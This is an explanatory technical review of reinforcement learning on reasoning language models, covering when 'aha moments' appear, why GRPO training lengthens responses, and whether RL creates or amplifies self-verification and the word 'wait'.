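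Only repeated runs can show whether the training recipe consistently produces the jump. With a different random seed, the model sees problems in another order and samples different responses, so the jump might come at step 400, at step 900 or not at all. Averaging several runs could turn sharp jumps at different steps into a smooth rise, so each run needs its own curve. Confidence intervals calculated from one run don't cover this variation between runs. Kou and colleagues note that their intervals for the Olmo 3 checkpoints reflect only the randomness of sampling from a fixed model.

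A sudden rise in reward could also come from gradual improvement. The reward depends on the final answer, and a long solution fails if any essential step is wrong. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each right 90% of the time, it solves the problem about 35% of the time. With 95% accuracy per step, it solves the problem about 60% of the time, and with 99%, about 90% of the time. This effect might contribute to what Hu and colleagues call "step moments", sudden increases in the 7B model's accuracy and response length on benchmarks. AIME 2024 also has only 30 problems, so going from never solving one problem to always solving it raises the score by 3.3 percentage points. The argument applies less directly to response length, which has no all-or-nothing criterion, although the length limit can act as one.

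### Checkpoint spacing and first appearances

Open-Reasoner-Zero's curves cover every step, but outsiders have no checkpoints from around step 680 to test. Olmo 3 has checkpoints to test but lacks step-by-step coverage. Kou and colleagues tested the base model, steps 100, 200, 400, 700, 1,000, 1,400 and 1,900, and the final model. They could date the loss of the comma after "Wait" only to between steps 1,000 and 1,900, and it looked like a change of level rather than a steady trend.

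Measurements at widely spaced checkpoints can also miss rises and falls. The rate of "wait" rose by 12.1 per 1,000 tokens over the first 1,900 steps, to a peak of 17.0, but was 12.4 in the final model. If the final model comes from step 2,000, where Ai2's run ended, the rate fell by 4.6 in about 100 steps.

Defining onset as the first time a rate crosses some threshold can also give an onset date to a behavior that doesn't last. Kou and colleagues treated "wait" as nearly absent below 0.05 occurrences per 1,000 tokens. In their own zero-RL run on Qwen3-4B, the rate started at 0.02, reached 0.08 at steps 100 and 200, and was back at 0.03 by step 400. A first-crossing rule would put an onset at or before step 100, while a comparison of the first and last checkpoints would find none. Kou and colleagues judged runs by their final model, so they counted the word as remaining absent in this run.

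First appearances are even less reliable for rare words, because they depend on how much text someone samples. Open-Reasoner-Zero's 32B base model wrote "wait" 0 times in about 424,000 tokens, and the trained model wrote it 4 times in 2.38 million. If the base model used the word at the trained model's rate, its sample would contain 0.7 instances on average and would have about a 49% chance of containing none. These counts are therefore almost no evidence that RL introduced the word.

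The choice of behavior can also change the onset date. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) cites one study that found self-reflection at epoch 0, before training had changed the model, and another in which a model learned to correct itself without phrases like "Wait, wait". Dating onset by a rise in keywords would give too late a date in the first case and might miss the behavior entirely in the second.

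### Does training have two phases?

Some researchers make the broader claim that reasoning RL goes through two phases. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides tokens into execution tokens, which carry out steps such as calculations, and planning tokens, which set the strategy. Early in training, the model becomes much more certain about the execution tokens. After that, most of the remaining room for improvement is in exploring strategies. The phases overlap, and the first may be short or absent in stronger models.

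The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) summarizes work in which responses first get shorter while the model picks up basic skills, then get longer as it learns to connect them. It places the "aha moment" in the second stage. It also describes a theoretical explanation, in which RL at first mostly samples tokens that already have fairly high probability and earn reward, and makes them more likely still. The best token may start out so rare that RL samples it only after a long delay, and its probability rises only then.

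Hu and colleagues report that response length in Open-Reasoner-Zero rose steadily across their model sizes, apart from fluctuations at 32B, and describe no initial decline. The run therefore doesn't clearly fit a two-phase scheme in which the model first learns the answer format quickly and the jump near step 680 starts the second phase. The version of the theory based on token certainty could still hold, since it doesn't require responses to get shorter. But if strong models can skip the first phase, a run without one doesn't count against the theory unless someone specifies beforehand which models are strong enough. Easy skills improving before hard ones would also look like two phases even if there were no boundary between them, and sorting tokens into planning and execution introduces classification errors.

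*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) avoids the classification problem by using an artificial task with a completely known grammar. Each step in a solution rewrites one expression as another, so a program can check it against the rules and determine its type. RL first strengthened the basic single-step rewrites. The model shifted only later towards valid shortcuts that combine several steps and had never appeared as basic actions in its training. These shortcuts helped most on the hardest problems, where solutions made of single steps tended to exceed the length limit. This is good evidence that shortcuts can emerge after basic steps strengthen. It also shows how a length limit can contribute to late gains, since a shortcut can make a previously unreachable solution short enough to fit. Natural-language reasoning has no such grammar, so dating the same shift in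 an open run still depends on keywords, judges or human readers.

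## Why do responses grow longer during training?

Software can measure response length by counting tokens, without a keyword list or judge. Explaining why length rises is much harder. Responses may grow because longer reasoning solves more problems, because the model fails to stop, or because the loss penalizes long wrong answers too lightly.

### The curves

Zeng and colleagues found that responses grew longer in nine of their ten base models. DeepSeek-Math-7B's responses went from around 300 tokens to over 1,200 in 80 iterations. Length also grew at all four sizes of Open-Reasoner-Zero, and Hu and colleagues note that the 32B model's reward kept rising even as its response length fluctuated. In *DAPO*, length stagnated or fell for considerable periods, so the DAPO team uses both length and validation accuracy to judge whether a run is going wrong.

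In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied zero RL to a trillion-parameter base model. Response length rose steadily over the first 2,800 steps and kept rising after they switched to harder problems. But they also doubled the length limit every 800 steps, starting from about 4,000 tokens, so the limit should have reached about 32,000 by step 2,800. We therefore can't tell from the curve how much of the growth came from the model's own tendency to write more and how much from the higher limit.

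In some runs, responses do not grow longer. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), the RL-trained models all averaged between 433 and 557 tokens on MATH-500, compared with 466 for the base model. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), median length fell during training for both models, Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B. Outside mathematics, plain GRPO drove responses to nearly zero length in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026).

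### Finished and unfinished responses

The two measures that Zeng and colleagues plot side by side help to interpret such curves. The clip ratio is the share of responses cut off at the length limit (unrelated to the clipping in GRPO's objective), and the average stopped length covers only those that ended normally. If $c$ is the clip ratio and $L_{max}$ the limit, the overall average is

$$\bar{L} = c\,L_{max} + (1-c)\,\bar{L}_{stop}$$

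The tests allowed about 16,000 tokens per response. If finished responses average 600 tokens throughout a run, but the clip ratio (the share of responses cut off at the limit) rises from 2% to 10%, the overall average rises from 908 to 2,140 tokens solely because more responses reach the limit.

For most of the models, the clip ratio stayed below 5% while the stopped length rose steadily, so the growth was real. But many of Mistral-7B's responses hit the limit, its stopped length fluctuated widely, and Zeng and colleagues found gibberish in a mix of languages when they read the responses. Mistral-7B is one of the nine models whose length rose, so at most eight grew in a healthy way. Its accuracy on GSM8K still rose from 21.2% to 75.0%, so not all of its output can have been gibberish.

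Qwen2.5-Math-7B was the only model whose responses didn't grow longer. Its stopped length barely changed under either PPO or GRPO, and its average length moved mostly with the clip ratio. Zeng and colleagues suggest that its 4,000-token context left little room for longer responses and the training problems were too easy for it.

As the first suggestion implies, the stopped length can miss growth in responses. If a model's longer solutions start running into the limit, they drop out of the measure, which can then stay flat even though the model's solutions are getting longer. A finished response can also contain a lot of padding, so a rising stopped length with few cut-offs rules out endless repetition but doesn't show that the extra text is useful.

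### How GRPO makes long wrong answers cheap

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that part of the growth comes from the training objective itself. Standard GRPO averages over the tokens of each response and then over the responses in the group. Leaving out clipping and the KL penalty, it maximizes

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_i\Big(\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_t \rho_{i,t}\,A_i\Big)$$

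where $L_i$ is the number of tokens in response $i$ and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability ratio for token $t$. Each token therefore carries a weight of $A_i/L_i$, apart from the shared factor $1/G$.

In the earlier group of 8 rollouts with 2 correct, each wrong response has an advantage of −0.58. Each token therefore gets a weight of −0.0058 in a wrong response of 100 tokens, and −0.00058 in one of 1,000 tokens. Both responses receive the same total penalty, but the long one spreads it over ten times as many tokens.

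To see why this affects length, suppose two wrong responses start identically, but one stops after 100 tokens and the other continues to 1,000. The update puts ten times as much weight on discouraging the choice to stop as on discouraging the choice to continue. For two correct responses, the update instead favors stopping. Liu and colleagues therefore expect GRPO to make correct answers shorter and wrong answers longer.

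The net effect depends on the mix of correct and wrong responses. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that low accuracy makes responses longer and high accuracy makes them shorter, but the effect is fairly small in GRPO because the contributions of correct and wrong responses roughly balance. The effect is larger in GSPO, a variant that computes one probability ratio for the whole response. In *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026), where a model has to list many objects, the same averaging favored shorter outputs because shorter rollouts were more likely to have a positive advantage early in training.

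Liu and colleagues call their corrected version Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"). It replaces the response's own length with a constant $C$, such as the maximum length, and stops dividing the advantage by the standard deviation:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{C}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\tilde{A}_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\tilde{A}_i\big), \qquad \tilde{A}_i = r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)$$

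With $C$ set to 1,000, the weights in the example become:

| Weight per token | GRPO, 100 tokens | GRPO, 1,000 tokens | Dr. GRPO, either length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct response | +0.0173 | +0.00173 | +0.00075 |
| Wrong response | −0.0058 | −0.00058 | −0.00025 |

They compared GRPO with the corrected objective, Dr. GRPO, by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on questions from MATH. At first, length rose along with reward under both. Once the reward gains slowed, responses kept getting longer under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO, and wrong answers on the benchmarks ended up much shorter with Dr. GRPO. They also trained a Llama-3.2-3B model that had received extra mathematical pretraining. Under GRPO its accuracy and length rose together, as R1-Zero's had, while Dr. GRPO reduced the growth in length. Someone who saw only the GRPO curves could easily conclude that long reasoning had emerged in Llama too.

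The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the length term, because Dr. GRPO also stops dividing by the standard deviation. That division gives extra weight to problems that the model nearly always or nearly never solves. Hard problems tend to produce long responses, so removing the extra weight could plausibly affect length too. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes higher gradient variance as a drawback of the correction.

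### Growth without that bias

SimpleRL-Zoo's published objective weights every token in a group equally, as DAPO's does:

$$\frac{1}{\sum_i L_i}\sum_i\sum_t \rho_{i,t}\,A_i$$

Responses grew in these runs anyway, and they grew at first under Dr. GRPO, so the bias can't be the only cause.

Averaging the loss within each response is probably one cause, though. The DAPO team found that it led to an unhealthy rise in length and in entropy (the randomness of the model's token choices). They think it penalized gibberish and repetition too weakly in very long responses. Averaging over all tokens instead made the growth steadier but added only one point on AIME 2024 (from 41% to 42%).

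The evidence from SimpleRL-Zoo is a bit less certain. Zeng and colleagues say they removed the division by response length, and that this was the default for GRPO in verl, their training software. Liu and colleagues inspected verl's PPO code and found that it does normalize by response length. These statements may refer to different parts or versions of the software. Even if a paper's formula omits the division, the code can still have the bias. Training software often processes a few responses at a time, and if it averages over each small batch separately, a batch with only one response brings the original bias back.

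Hu and colleagues don't specify how Open-Reasoner-Zero aggregates its loss. It uses PPO, whose textbook objective has no such bias, but Liu and colleagues looked at the code and list it among the implementations that divide by response length. Open-Reasoner-Zero also packs several responses into one training sequence. If the code averages over the packed sequence, those responses share a divisor, which would weaken the bias. Its length curves, including the jump near step 680, are therefore poor evidence that responses grow without the bias.

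Averaging over all tokens has a length effect of its own, which Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, call sign-length coupling. In the group with 2 correct and 6 wrong rollouts, the positive and negative advantages add up to the same size ($2 \times 1.73 \approx 6 \times 0.58$). But once every token counts equally, longer responses contribute more. If the wrong responses are twice as long on average, the total push away from them is twice the total push towards the correct ones. (Dr. GRPO has this property too. It is unbiased in the sense that it follows the gradient of expected reward, which is a different standard from keeping the two sides equal.)

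Huang and colleagues then changed only the aggregation rule. On DAPO's problems, averaging over all tokens gave slightly higher peak accuracy on Qwen2.5-Math-7B (35.95% against 35.78%), while averaging within each response did slightly better on Qwen3-1.7B (49.5% against 48.8%). They conclude that the better rule depends on how much response lengths vary and on the gap in length between correct and wrong responses.

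This helps explain an apparent contradiction between DAPO and Ring-Zero. Tang and colleagues summed over tokens in the first stage of training to encourage longer responses, then switched to averaging within each response to restrain length. DAPO made the opposite change to curb unhealthy growth. Both choices can make sense because dividing by length weakens both the reward for long correct responses and the penalty for long wrong ones. The division should therefore restrain length when long responses are mostly correct and let it grow when they are mostly repetition. Ring-Zero doesn't test this cleanly, since Tang and colleagues also restarted from a retrained model and dropped the KL penalty when they switched.

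### When longer responses earn more reward

Length can also grow because longer attempts succeed more often. Imagine an update that multiplies the probability of each possible response by $1 + \eta A$, where $\eta$ is a small step size. Advantages average to zero, so the mean length changes by

$$\Delta \bar{L} = \eta\,\text{Cov}(L, A)$$

If the 2 correct rollouts have 1,000 tokens each and the 6 wrong ones have 600, the covariance is about 173. With $\eta = 0.01$, a single update raises the mean length by about 1.7 tokens, from 700. The mean length would fall if the correct rollouts were shorter than the wrong ones. Real training adjusts the probabilities of tokens instead of whole responses, so this calculation is only a rough guide, but it explains how a reward that doesn't depend on length can still change it.

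The lengths of correct and wrong responses have to be compared on the same problem. Across different problems, wrong responses may be longer just because hard problems take more steps and models fail them more often. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) includes a GRPO run on Qwen3-1.7B-Base in which wrong responses tended to be much longer than correct ones. This fits the account by Liu and colleagues, but differences between problems could also contribute to the gap.

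The relation between length and reward may explain why responses got shorter in some runs. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026), the reward depends on the log-probability the model gives to the reference answer. At the start of training, longer reasoning correlated with lower reward, and the reasoning got shorter. Its length later recovered in domains with checkable answers, but in other domains it fell to 10 tokens and stayed there. The researchers say they have no complete explanation.

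In mathematics, extra length does seem to pay, with quickly diminishing returns. After their third stage of training, Tang and colleagues could run their trillion-parameter model in three modes, each trained with its own length limit:

| Mode | Average tokens | AIME 2025 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 2,353 | 64.0% |
| Medium | 8,085 | 88.1% |
| High | 20,817 | 91.0% |

But much of the length RL had added earlier was unnecessary. After the first stage, Tang and colleagues took the shortest correct response to each problem, had the model remove segments it classified as redundant, and fine-tuned the original base model on the result. The new model wrote much more concisely and scored 88.1% on AIME 2026, up from 84.2%. RL had evidently rewarded long responses that contained useful reasoning without removing the parts that weren't needed.

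Some algorithms discourage long responses even without an explicit length penalty. PPO has a discount factor $\gamma$, and when it is below 1, a reward is worth less the further away it is. With $\gamma = 0.999$, a final reward of 1 is worth about 0.90 at the start of a 100-token response but only 0.37 at the start of a 1,000-token one. Hu and colleagues found that values below 1 made responses shorter and reduced final performance, so they set $\gamma$ to 1.

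### What changes the curve

Several projects changed one part of a training recipe and tracked how response length changed. "Accuracy" in the table means benchmark accuracy, except in the last row, where it means training reward.

| Change | Model | Effect on length | Effect on accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problems instead of hard ones | Qwen2.5-7B | Fell during training | Lower | Zeng and colleagues |
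| Hard problems instead of easy ones | Mistral-7B | Rose sharply | No improvement | Zeng and colleagues |
| −1 for breaking the answer format | Llama-3.1-8B | Rose rapidly early on | No improvement, then collapse | Zeng and colleagues |
| −1 for breaking the answer format | Qwen2.5-7B | Fell late in training | Fell late in training | Zeng and colleagues |
| Only 1 or 4 rollouts per problem | Mistral-24B | Rose rapidly | No matching improvement | Zeng and colleagues |
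| SFT on short solutions before RL | Mistral-24B | Lower maximum | Lower maximum | Zeng and colleagues |
| KL penalty added | Qwen2.5-7B | Grew less | Lower | Hu and colleagues |
| Limit of 32,000 tokens instead of 16,000 | 104B Ling model | Much longer | Slightly higher | Tang and colleagues |

Harder problems made both Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B write more, but apparently for opposite reasons. Qwen2.5-7B could solve enough of them to earn reward, and its accuracy was highest on the hard set. Mistral-7B could rarely solve them, so it got little useful signal and its training broke down. Response length alone wouldn't distinguish these cases. The problem sets also differed in style as well as difficulty, since only the easy set includes GSM8K.

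In a related result, Hu and colleagues found that training on larger datasets produced longer responses and higher reward than training on MATH's 7,500 training problems alone. The larger datasets were also more diverse, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the number of problems from that of their variety.

The format penalty also both lengthened and shortened responses. It required the model to put its final answer in a LaTeX box, so correct answers outside a box scored −1. Llama-3.1-8B often left out the box early in training and lost reward on some correct answers. Qwen2.5-7B used the box from the start and had problems only later. Tang and colleagues compared two format rewards on their 104B model. With one, length grew out of control without any gain in reward, while the other taught the model to stop properly.

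Prompts matter partly because they affect response length at the start of training. A base model may continue the question instead of answering it, in which case its initial response length reflects rambling. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 69.0% on MATH-500 with no template but 0.0% with the template DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. In preliminary experiments, Zeng and colleagues found that complex prompts made weaker base models produce large amounts of irrelevant text early in training, which led to instability. These results are weaker evidence than the difficulty ablation, but they suggest that some early changes in length come from learning to answer and stop.

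The update rule also affects response length. Tang and colleagues compared GRPO, DAPO, GSPO and CISPO on the 104B model, with the same data and learning rate. Length grew faster under DAPO and CISPO, which give rare tokens more weight than GRPO does, and those runs were also less stable. GSPO produced little growth. The algorithms differ in more than one way, so the comparison links length to the update rule as a whole, not specifically to how it averages the loss.

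The length limit's effect on training depends on how cut-off responses are treated. Counting them as failures, as DAPO's baseline did by default, pushes the model to finish earlier, even when a long solution was going well. Excluding them from the loss raised the baseline's AIME 2024 score from 30% to 36%. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* suggests that the same pressure may explain why responses got shorter in its runs, since shorter responses are more likely to finish within the token budget.

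Raising the limit reduces that pressure, but the benefit varies. DeepSeek reported that accuracy jumped along with length when it doubled R1-Zero's limit. On the 104B model, doubling the limit to 32,000 tokens mostly added redundant text. The benefit presumably depends on how many useful solutions the old limit was cutting off.

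## Does RL create self-verification or amplify what was already there?

Some of the extra text in longer responses consists of checks, such as substituting an answer back into an equation or trying another approach after finding a contradiction. RL could create this behavior or make it more frequent in a model that already has it. The evidence strongly suggests that the use of the word "wait" comes from training data from before RL. The evidence on checking in general is more mixed, partly because it relies on less reliable measurements.

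### Models that rarely checked before RL

The best evidence that RL creates self-verification comes from Mistral-Small-24B in SimpleRL-Zoo. Zeng and colleagues used GPT-4o to label the model's responses to OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, at intervals during training. The share of responses with behaviors such as verification and backtracking rose from nearly 0% to about 50%. Verification and enumeration also increased about 3- to 4-fold in Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Math-7B. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B showed strong reasoning behaviors from the start and hardly changed.

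One of the printed Mistral-24B responses clearly shows a useful check. The problem is to find $b$ and nonzero $a$ such that $(x-a)^2(x-b) = f(x) - f(a)$, where $f(x) = x^3 + 3x^2 + 1$. The trained model tries $b = 0$, gets $a = -3/2$ from one condition, and substitutes both into a second condition. The result is 9/4 when it should be 0, so the model writes "Let's try another possibility" and ends with the correct pair, $(-2, 1)$. The base model answers $(-1, -1)$ without checking.

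The starting level of nearly 0% is harder to interpret because the base model didn't always handle the prompt's chat format well. In another printed example, its entire response is "Step-by-step solution:" followed by a fragment of chat formatting, so there is no solution to check. Counting checks only among responses that attempt a solution would show how much of the increase comes from the model learning to answer at all. Zeng and colleagues also include Mistral-24B among the models whose verification rose 3- to 4-fold. That is hard to reconcile with a rise from nearly 0% to 50%, since a 4-fold increase to 50% must start at 12.5%.

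They also argue that RL adds something new based on pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ responses is correct. If RL only made correct solutions the base model could already produce more likely, the base model should catch up given many attempts. On AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 (another competition), the trained Mistral-24B stayed 13 to 30 percentage points ahead for $k$ up to 128. This is decent evidence that RL did more than change how often the model gives answers that were already common. But the result measures problem solving rather than self-verification, and RL could still have amplified correct solutions that the base model produces less than once in 128 attempts.

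### What "nearly 0%" can hide

GRPO can only directly reward text that the model has sampled, so a check that never appears in any rollout might become more likely only as a side effect of other changes. When RL seems to create self-verification in these runs, it may often be amplifying a behavior that was already present but very rare.

SimpleRL-Zoo sampled 8 responses to each of 1,024 problems per iteration, or 8,192 in total. If 1 in 1,000 base-model responses contained a check, about 8 would appear in the first iteration. To reach 50% of responses, the odds of a check would have to grow about 999-fold. Over 100 iterations, this takes a growth factor of

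$$999^{1/100} \approx 1.07$$

per iteration. That's a modest increase if responses with checks earn more reward on average. Meanwhile, a test of 500 base-model responses would have about a 61% chance of containing no checks at all, so the behavior would seem to have appeared from nothing.

Sampling the base model tens of thousands of times, with a prompt it can follow, would help show whether RL creates self-verification or amplifies it. If the checks appeared in 1 in 1,000 samples, amplification would be enough to explain the curve, but if they didn't, the case for creation would be much stronger. The base weights and training problems are public, so the experiment seems fairly inexpensive to run.

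### New features inside the model

Researchers can also look for new behavior in a model's internal activations. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) does this with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. (RLVR is short for RL with verifiable rewards.) The researchers trained models separately on problems that were easy, medium or hard for the base model, where "hard" meant that it failed all 8 attempts. They then scored each feature $i$ by how selectively it responds to a preset vocabulary of reasoning words:

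$$\text{score}_i = \frac{\mu_i^{+}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{+}}\, H_i^{\alpha} - \frac{\mu_i^{-}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{-}}$$

$\mu_i^{+}$ is the feature's average activation on reasoning words, and $\mu_i^{-}$ is its average on other tokens. $H_i$ is higher when the feature responds to many groups of reasoning words instead of one, and $\alpha$ sets how much $H_i$ matters.

The researchers counted a feature as newly emerging at one difficulty level if its score rose consistently over training and its gain was in the top 0.5%, while at the other two levels it showed little or no such trend and gained at most half as much. Five features met these criteria with easy problems, 4 with medium ones and 35 with hard ones. They conclude that hard problems can induce qualitatively new reasoning features.

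The criterion doesn't require a feature to be absent at the start, so "emerging" could also describe a weak feature that grew. A feature's score is its share of total activation, so it could rise because other features became less active. The researchers trained the autoencoder on the final model from a run on all the problems, then used it to find that model's features in earlier checkpoints. If the base model represented the same thing differently, the autoencoder could easily miss it.

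It also isn't clear that the new features have much to do with verification. Training on hard problems produced the most new features but scored 65.0% on MATH-500, compared with 72.2% for training on the full dataset. In the example responses, it often weakened existing reasoning features and strengthened ones for details such as LaTeX subscripts and the letters that label points in geometry. Training on medium problems produced the fewest new features but strengthened ones linked to drawing conclusions and verifying proofs. The features that seem closest to self-verification were therefore mostly existing ones that RL strengthened.

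### Reflection before any RL

Several base models already reflect on their reasoning before RL. Liu and colleagues found this in DeepSeek-V3-Base, the starting point for R1-Zero. Gandhi and colleagues, whose list of behaviors SimpleRL-Zoo adapted, argue that habits such as verification and backtracking enable a model to improve by training on its own attempts. On that view, a base model needs some of these habits for RL to work well.

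The results for Qwen2.5-7B and 32B fit this account. Zeng and colleagues attribute the models' early reflection to the large amount of synthetic data in their pretraining. Most early open replications of R1-Zero used Qwen2.5 models, so reflection after training is weak evidence that RL created it. Testing that claim also requires measuring reflection in the base model, with the same prompt and sampling settings.

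By contrast, Mistral-7B's judged behaviors started low and stayed low, although RL greatly improved its GSM8K score. RL with a correctness reward evidently doesn't produce verification in every model that lacks it. Mistral-7B may have started with too little verification for RL to amplify, or its training may have had other problems.

### Where "wait" comes from

The word "wait" is much easier to trace than verification because a program can count it without a judge. Kou and colleagues counted it in the outputs of 120 models, including base models, their RL-trained descendants and models fine-tuned on reasoning traces. The table shows some of the rates per 1,000 tokens on MATH-500.

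| Model | Training step | "Wait" before | "Wait" after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | Zero RL | 0 | <0.01 | 10.8% | 91.4% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo Mistral-24B | Zero RL | 0 | <0.01 | 21.4% | 75.8% |
| General-Reasoner Qwen3-4B | Zero RL | <0.01 | 0.29 | 71.2% | 79.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | SFT on R1's outputs | <0.01 | 3.25 | 35.8% | 89.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B | Mid-training | 0.04 | 4.03 | 0.1% | 35.7% |
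| Olmo 3 7B RL-Zero | Zero RL | 5.07 | 12.68 | 52.3% | 84.9% |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | Zero RL | 4.95 | 6.62 | 65.8% | 76.4% |
| MiMo-7B-SFT | SFT | 4.95 | 3.77 | 65.8% | 85.6% |
| MiMo-7B-RL | RL after SFT | 3.77 | 6.65 | 85.6% | 87.6% |

In the main result, 18 zero-RL runs started from base models that used "wait" less than 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens, and 17 of them stayed below that level after training. Kou and colleagues report a median accuracy gain of 42.9 percentage points. Judging by their full results, this is the median for those 17 runs, and including the exception lowers it to about 41. Some of the gain probably comes from learning to answer in the expected format. Open-Reasoner-Zero's base model, for example, scored only 10.8% with its training prompt.

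The 18 runs have limited variety, since 17 started from Qwen models and the other from Mistral-24B. This is partly because Kou and colleagues added a rule after seeing surprisingly low accuracy in their first tests of non-Qwen models. They counted a released model only if it reached at least half of its published MATH-500 score in their evaluation and fewer than 20% of its responses were cut off. DeepSeek-Math-7B narrowly failed, with 19.2% against a published 39.6%. The rule doesn't seem to have favored the conclusion, because DeepSeek-Math-7B never wrote "wait" after training either. Without the rule, the count is 22 of 23.

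The exception is Qwen3-4B as trained by General-Reasoner, a project that extends zero RL beyond mathematics. The base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens. The trained model wrote it 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, mostly in apparent self-corrections such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here." In repeated tests with other sampling settings and seeds, the rate ranged from 0.14 to 0.37 and always stayed above the threshold.

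Kou and colleagues suspect that the word was latent in this base model, because Qwen3's pretraining included a stage with more reasoning data, though it isn't clear whether that stage contained reasoning traces. But the word appeared only 0.03 times per 1,000 tokens at the end of their own GRPO run from Qwen3-4B, and 0.04 times at the end of General-Reasoner's run on the larger Qwen3-14B, so the training recipe must have contributed too. The exception also shows that zero RL can sometimes bring a nearly absent word into regular use.

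In Olmo 3, the word "wait" became common during mid-training, the stage in which Ai2 deliberately added reasoning traces. It appeared at most 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens in the pretraining checkpoints and 4.03 times after mid-training. The later checkpoint also solved far more problems (35.7% against 0.1%), so some of the increase could come from the model starting to write solutions where "wait" makes sense. This is less likely to be the full explanation, because the model also used the word differently. Human annotators judged 15 of 27 sampled uses after mid-training to be reflective, compared with 2 of 27 before.

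This timing doesn't show which examples taught the model to use "wait". Finding out would require repeating mid-training without the reasoning traces, which would be expensive. Comparisons with other models also suggest that the traces taught it. The base models of MiMo-7B and SmolLM3-3B, whose pretraining included reasoning data, write the word 4.95 and 4.18 times per 1,000 tokens, compared with 0.16 times for the older OLMo 2 7B base.

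SFT on reasoning traces also introduces "wait" fairly reliably. Of 14 models trained this way from a base model that didn't use the word, 13 came to use it. The exception, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, opens sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead, even though it was trained on responses from a later version of R1.

None of this evidence directly tests R1-Zero. DeepSeek described "wait" as nearly absent early in that run and common late, as we would expect if RL had created the behavior. But it published no rate for the base model, and the largest zero-RL run in the count of 18 used a 32B model, which is much smaller than DeepSeek-V3-Base. R1-Zero could be an exception like General-Reasoner's Qwen3-4B, or DeepSeek-V3-Base could have written "wait" at a low but measurable rate before RL.

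### What RL does to an inherited "wait"

RL made the word more frequent in Olmo 3 RL-Zero, but the increase depended on the recipe. Kou and colleagues trained the same base model for 400 steps with their own version of GRPO, without a KL penalty. Their model ended up using the word at 0.81 times the base model's rate, while Ai2's run had reached 1.58 times that rate by the same step. Ai2 also left out the KL penalty, so its absence can't explain the difference. A version with a small KL penalty ended at 0.97 times the base rate, or 1.13 times among responses that finished. The two recipes differ in several other ways, and nobody has yet tested which of them matter.

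Applying RL directly to the MiMo base model raised the rate from 4.95 to 6.62. SFT on the same base lowered the rate to 3.77, and RL then raised it to 6.65. The nearly identical final rates could be a coincidence, but they suggest that MiMo's RL recipe may have pushed usage towards a similar level from either starting point. In Olmo 3 Think, where RL also followed SFT, the rate changed much less, rising from 3.86 to 4.52 in the 7B model and falling from 4.52 to 4.23 in the 32B model.

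We can't tell from a rising word count whether the model got better at noticing mistakes. To test this, Kou and colleagues took correct partial solutions and inserted one arithmetic error into a copy of each. They had checkpoints of Olmo 3 RL-Zero continue both versions and recorded whether "wait" appeared within two sentences.

| | "Wait" after an error | "Wait" without an error | Sensitivity ($d'$) |
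|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 47.1% | 19.9% | 0.77 |
| Final model | 73.7% | 25.4% | 1.29 |

Sensitivity is a standard measure from signal detection theory:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

The function $z$ converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve. A model that wrote "wait" equally often with and without a preceding error would have a $d'$ of 0, and using the word more often everywhere wouldn't increase $d'$. The rise from 0.77 to 1.29 is therefore good evidence that the word became more closely tied to errors. The base model already wrote "wait" more than twice as often after an error as without one, so RL strengthened an existing connection.

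The test covers only arithmetic errors that the researchers inserted, which may be easier to notice than a model's own conceptual mistakes. False alarms also became more common. More uses of markers such as "wait" don't mean proportionally more checks. On one problem that the base model, a middle checkpoint and the final model all solved, their responses used "wait" 10, 16 and 36 times, respectively. The base model's uses included "Wait, is that correct?", while the final model's also included statements such as "Wait, 2 is 2/1."

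### The seeded-marker experiment

To test whether RL amplifies habits a model already has, Kou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which doesn't use "wait", on 512 correct solutions in which sentences began with "Wait,". They registered a prediction that RL would amplify the word.

RL removed the word "wait" from the fine-tuned model's output. The model wrote it 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens after fine-tuning, but not once in about 3.1 million tokens after 400 steps of GRPO. Over the same steps, accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6% and average length fell from 2,466 tokens to 767. In a version seeded with only 64 solutions, the word almost disappeared too, falling from 1.60 uses per 1,000 tokens to 2 uses in about 2.5 million tokens.

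The length limit was an obvious possible cause of the decline. Of the fine-tuned model's responses, 48.4% hit the 3,072-token limit and earned no reward. If those responses contained more of the seeded word, RL would have discouraged the word by discouraging long responses. Kou and colleagues repeated the experiment with a limit of 8,192 tokens, which initially cut off 23.3% of responses. Among responses that finished, the word's rate still fell from 7.45 to less than 0.01. Length may have contributed to the decline in the first experiment, but it can't be the main explanation for the decline in the second.

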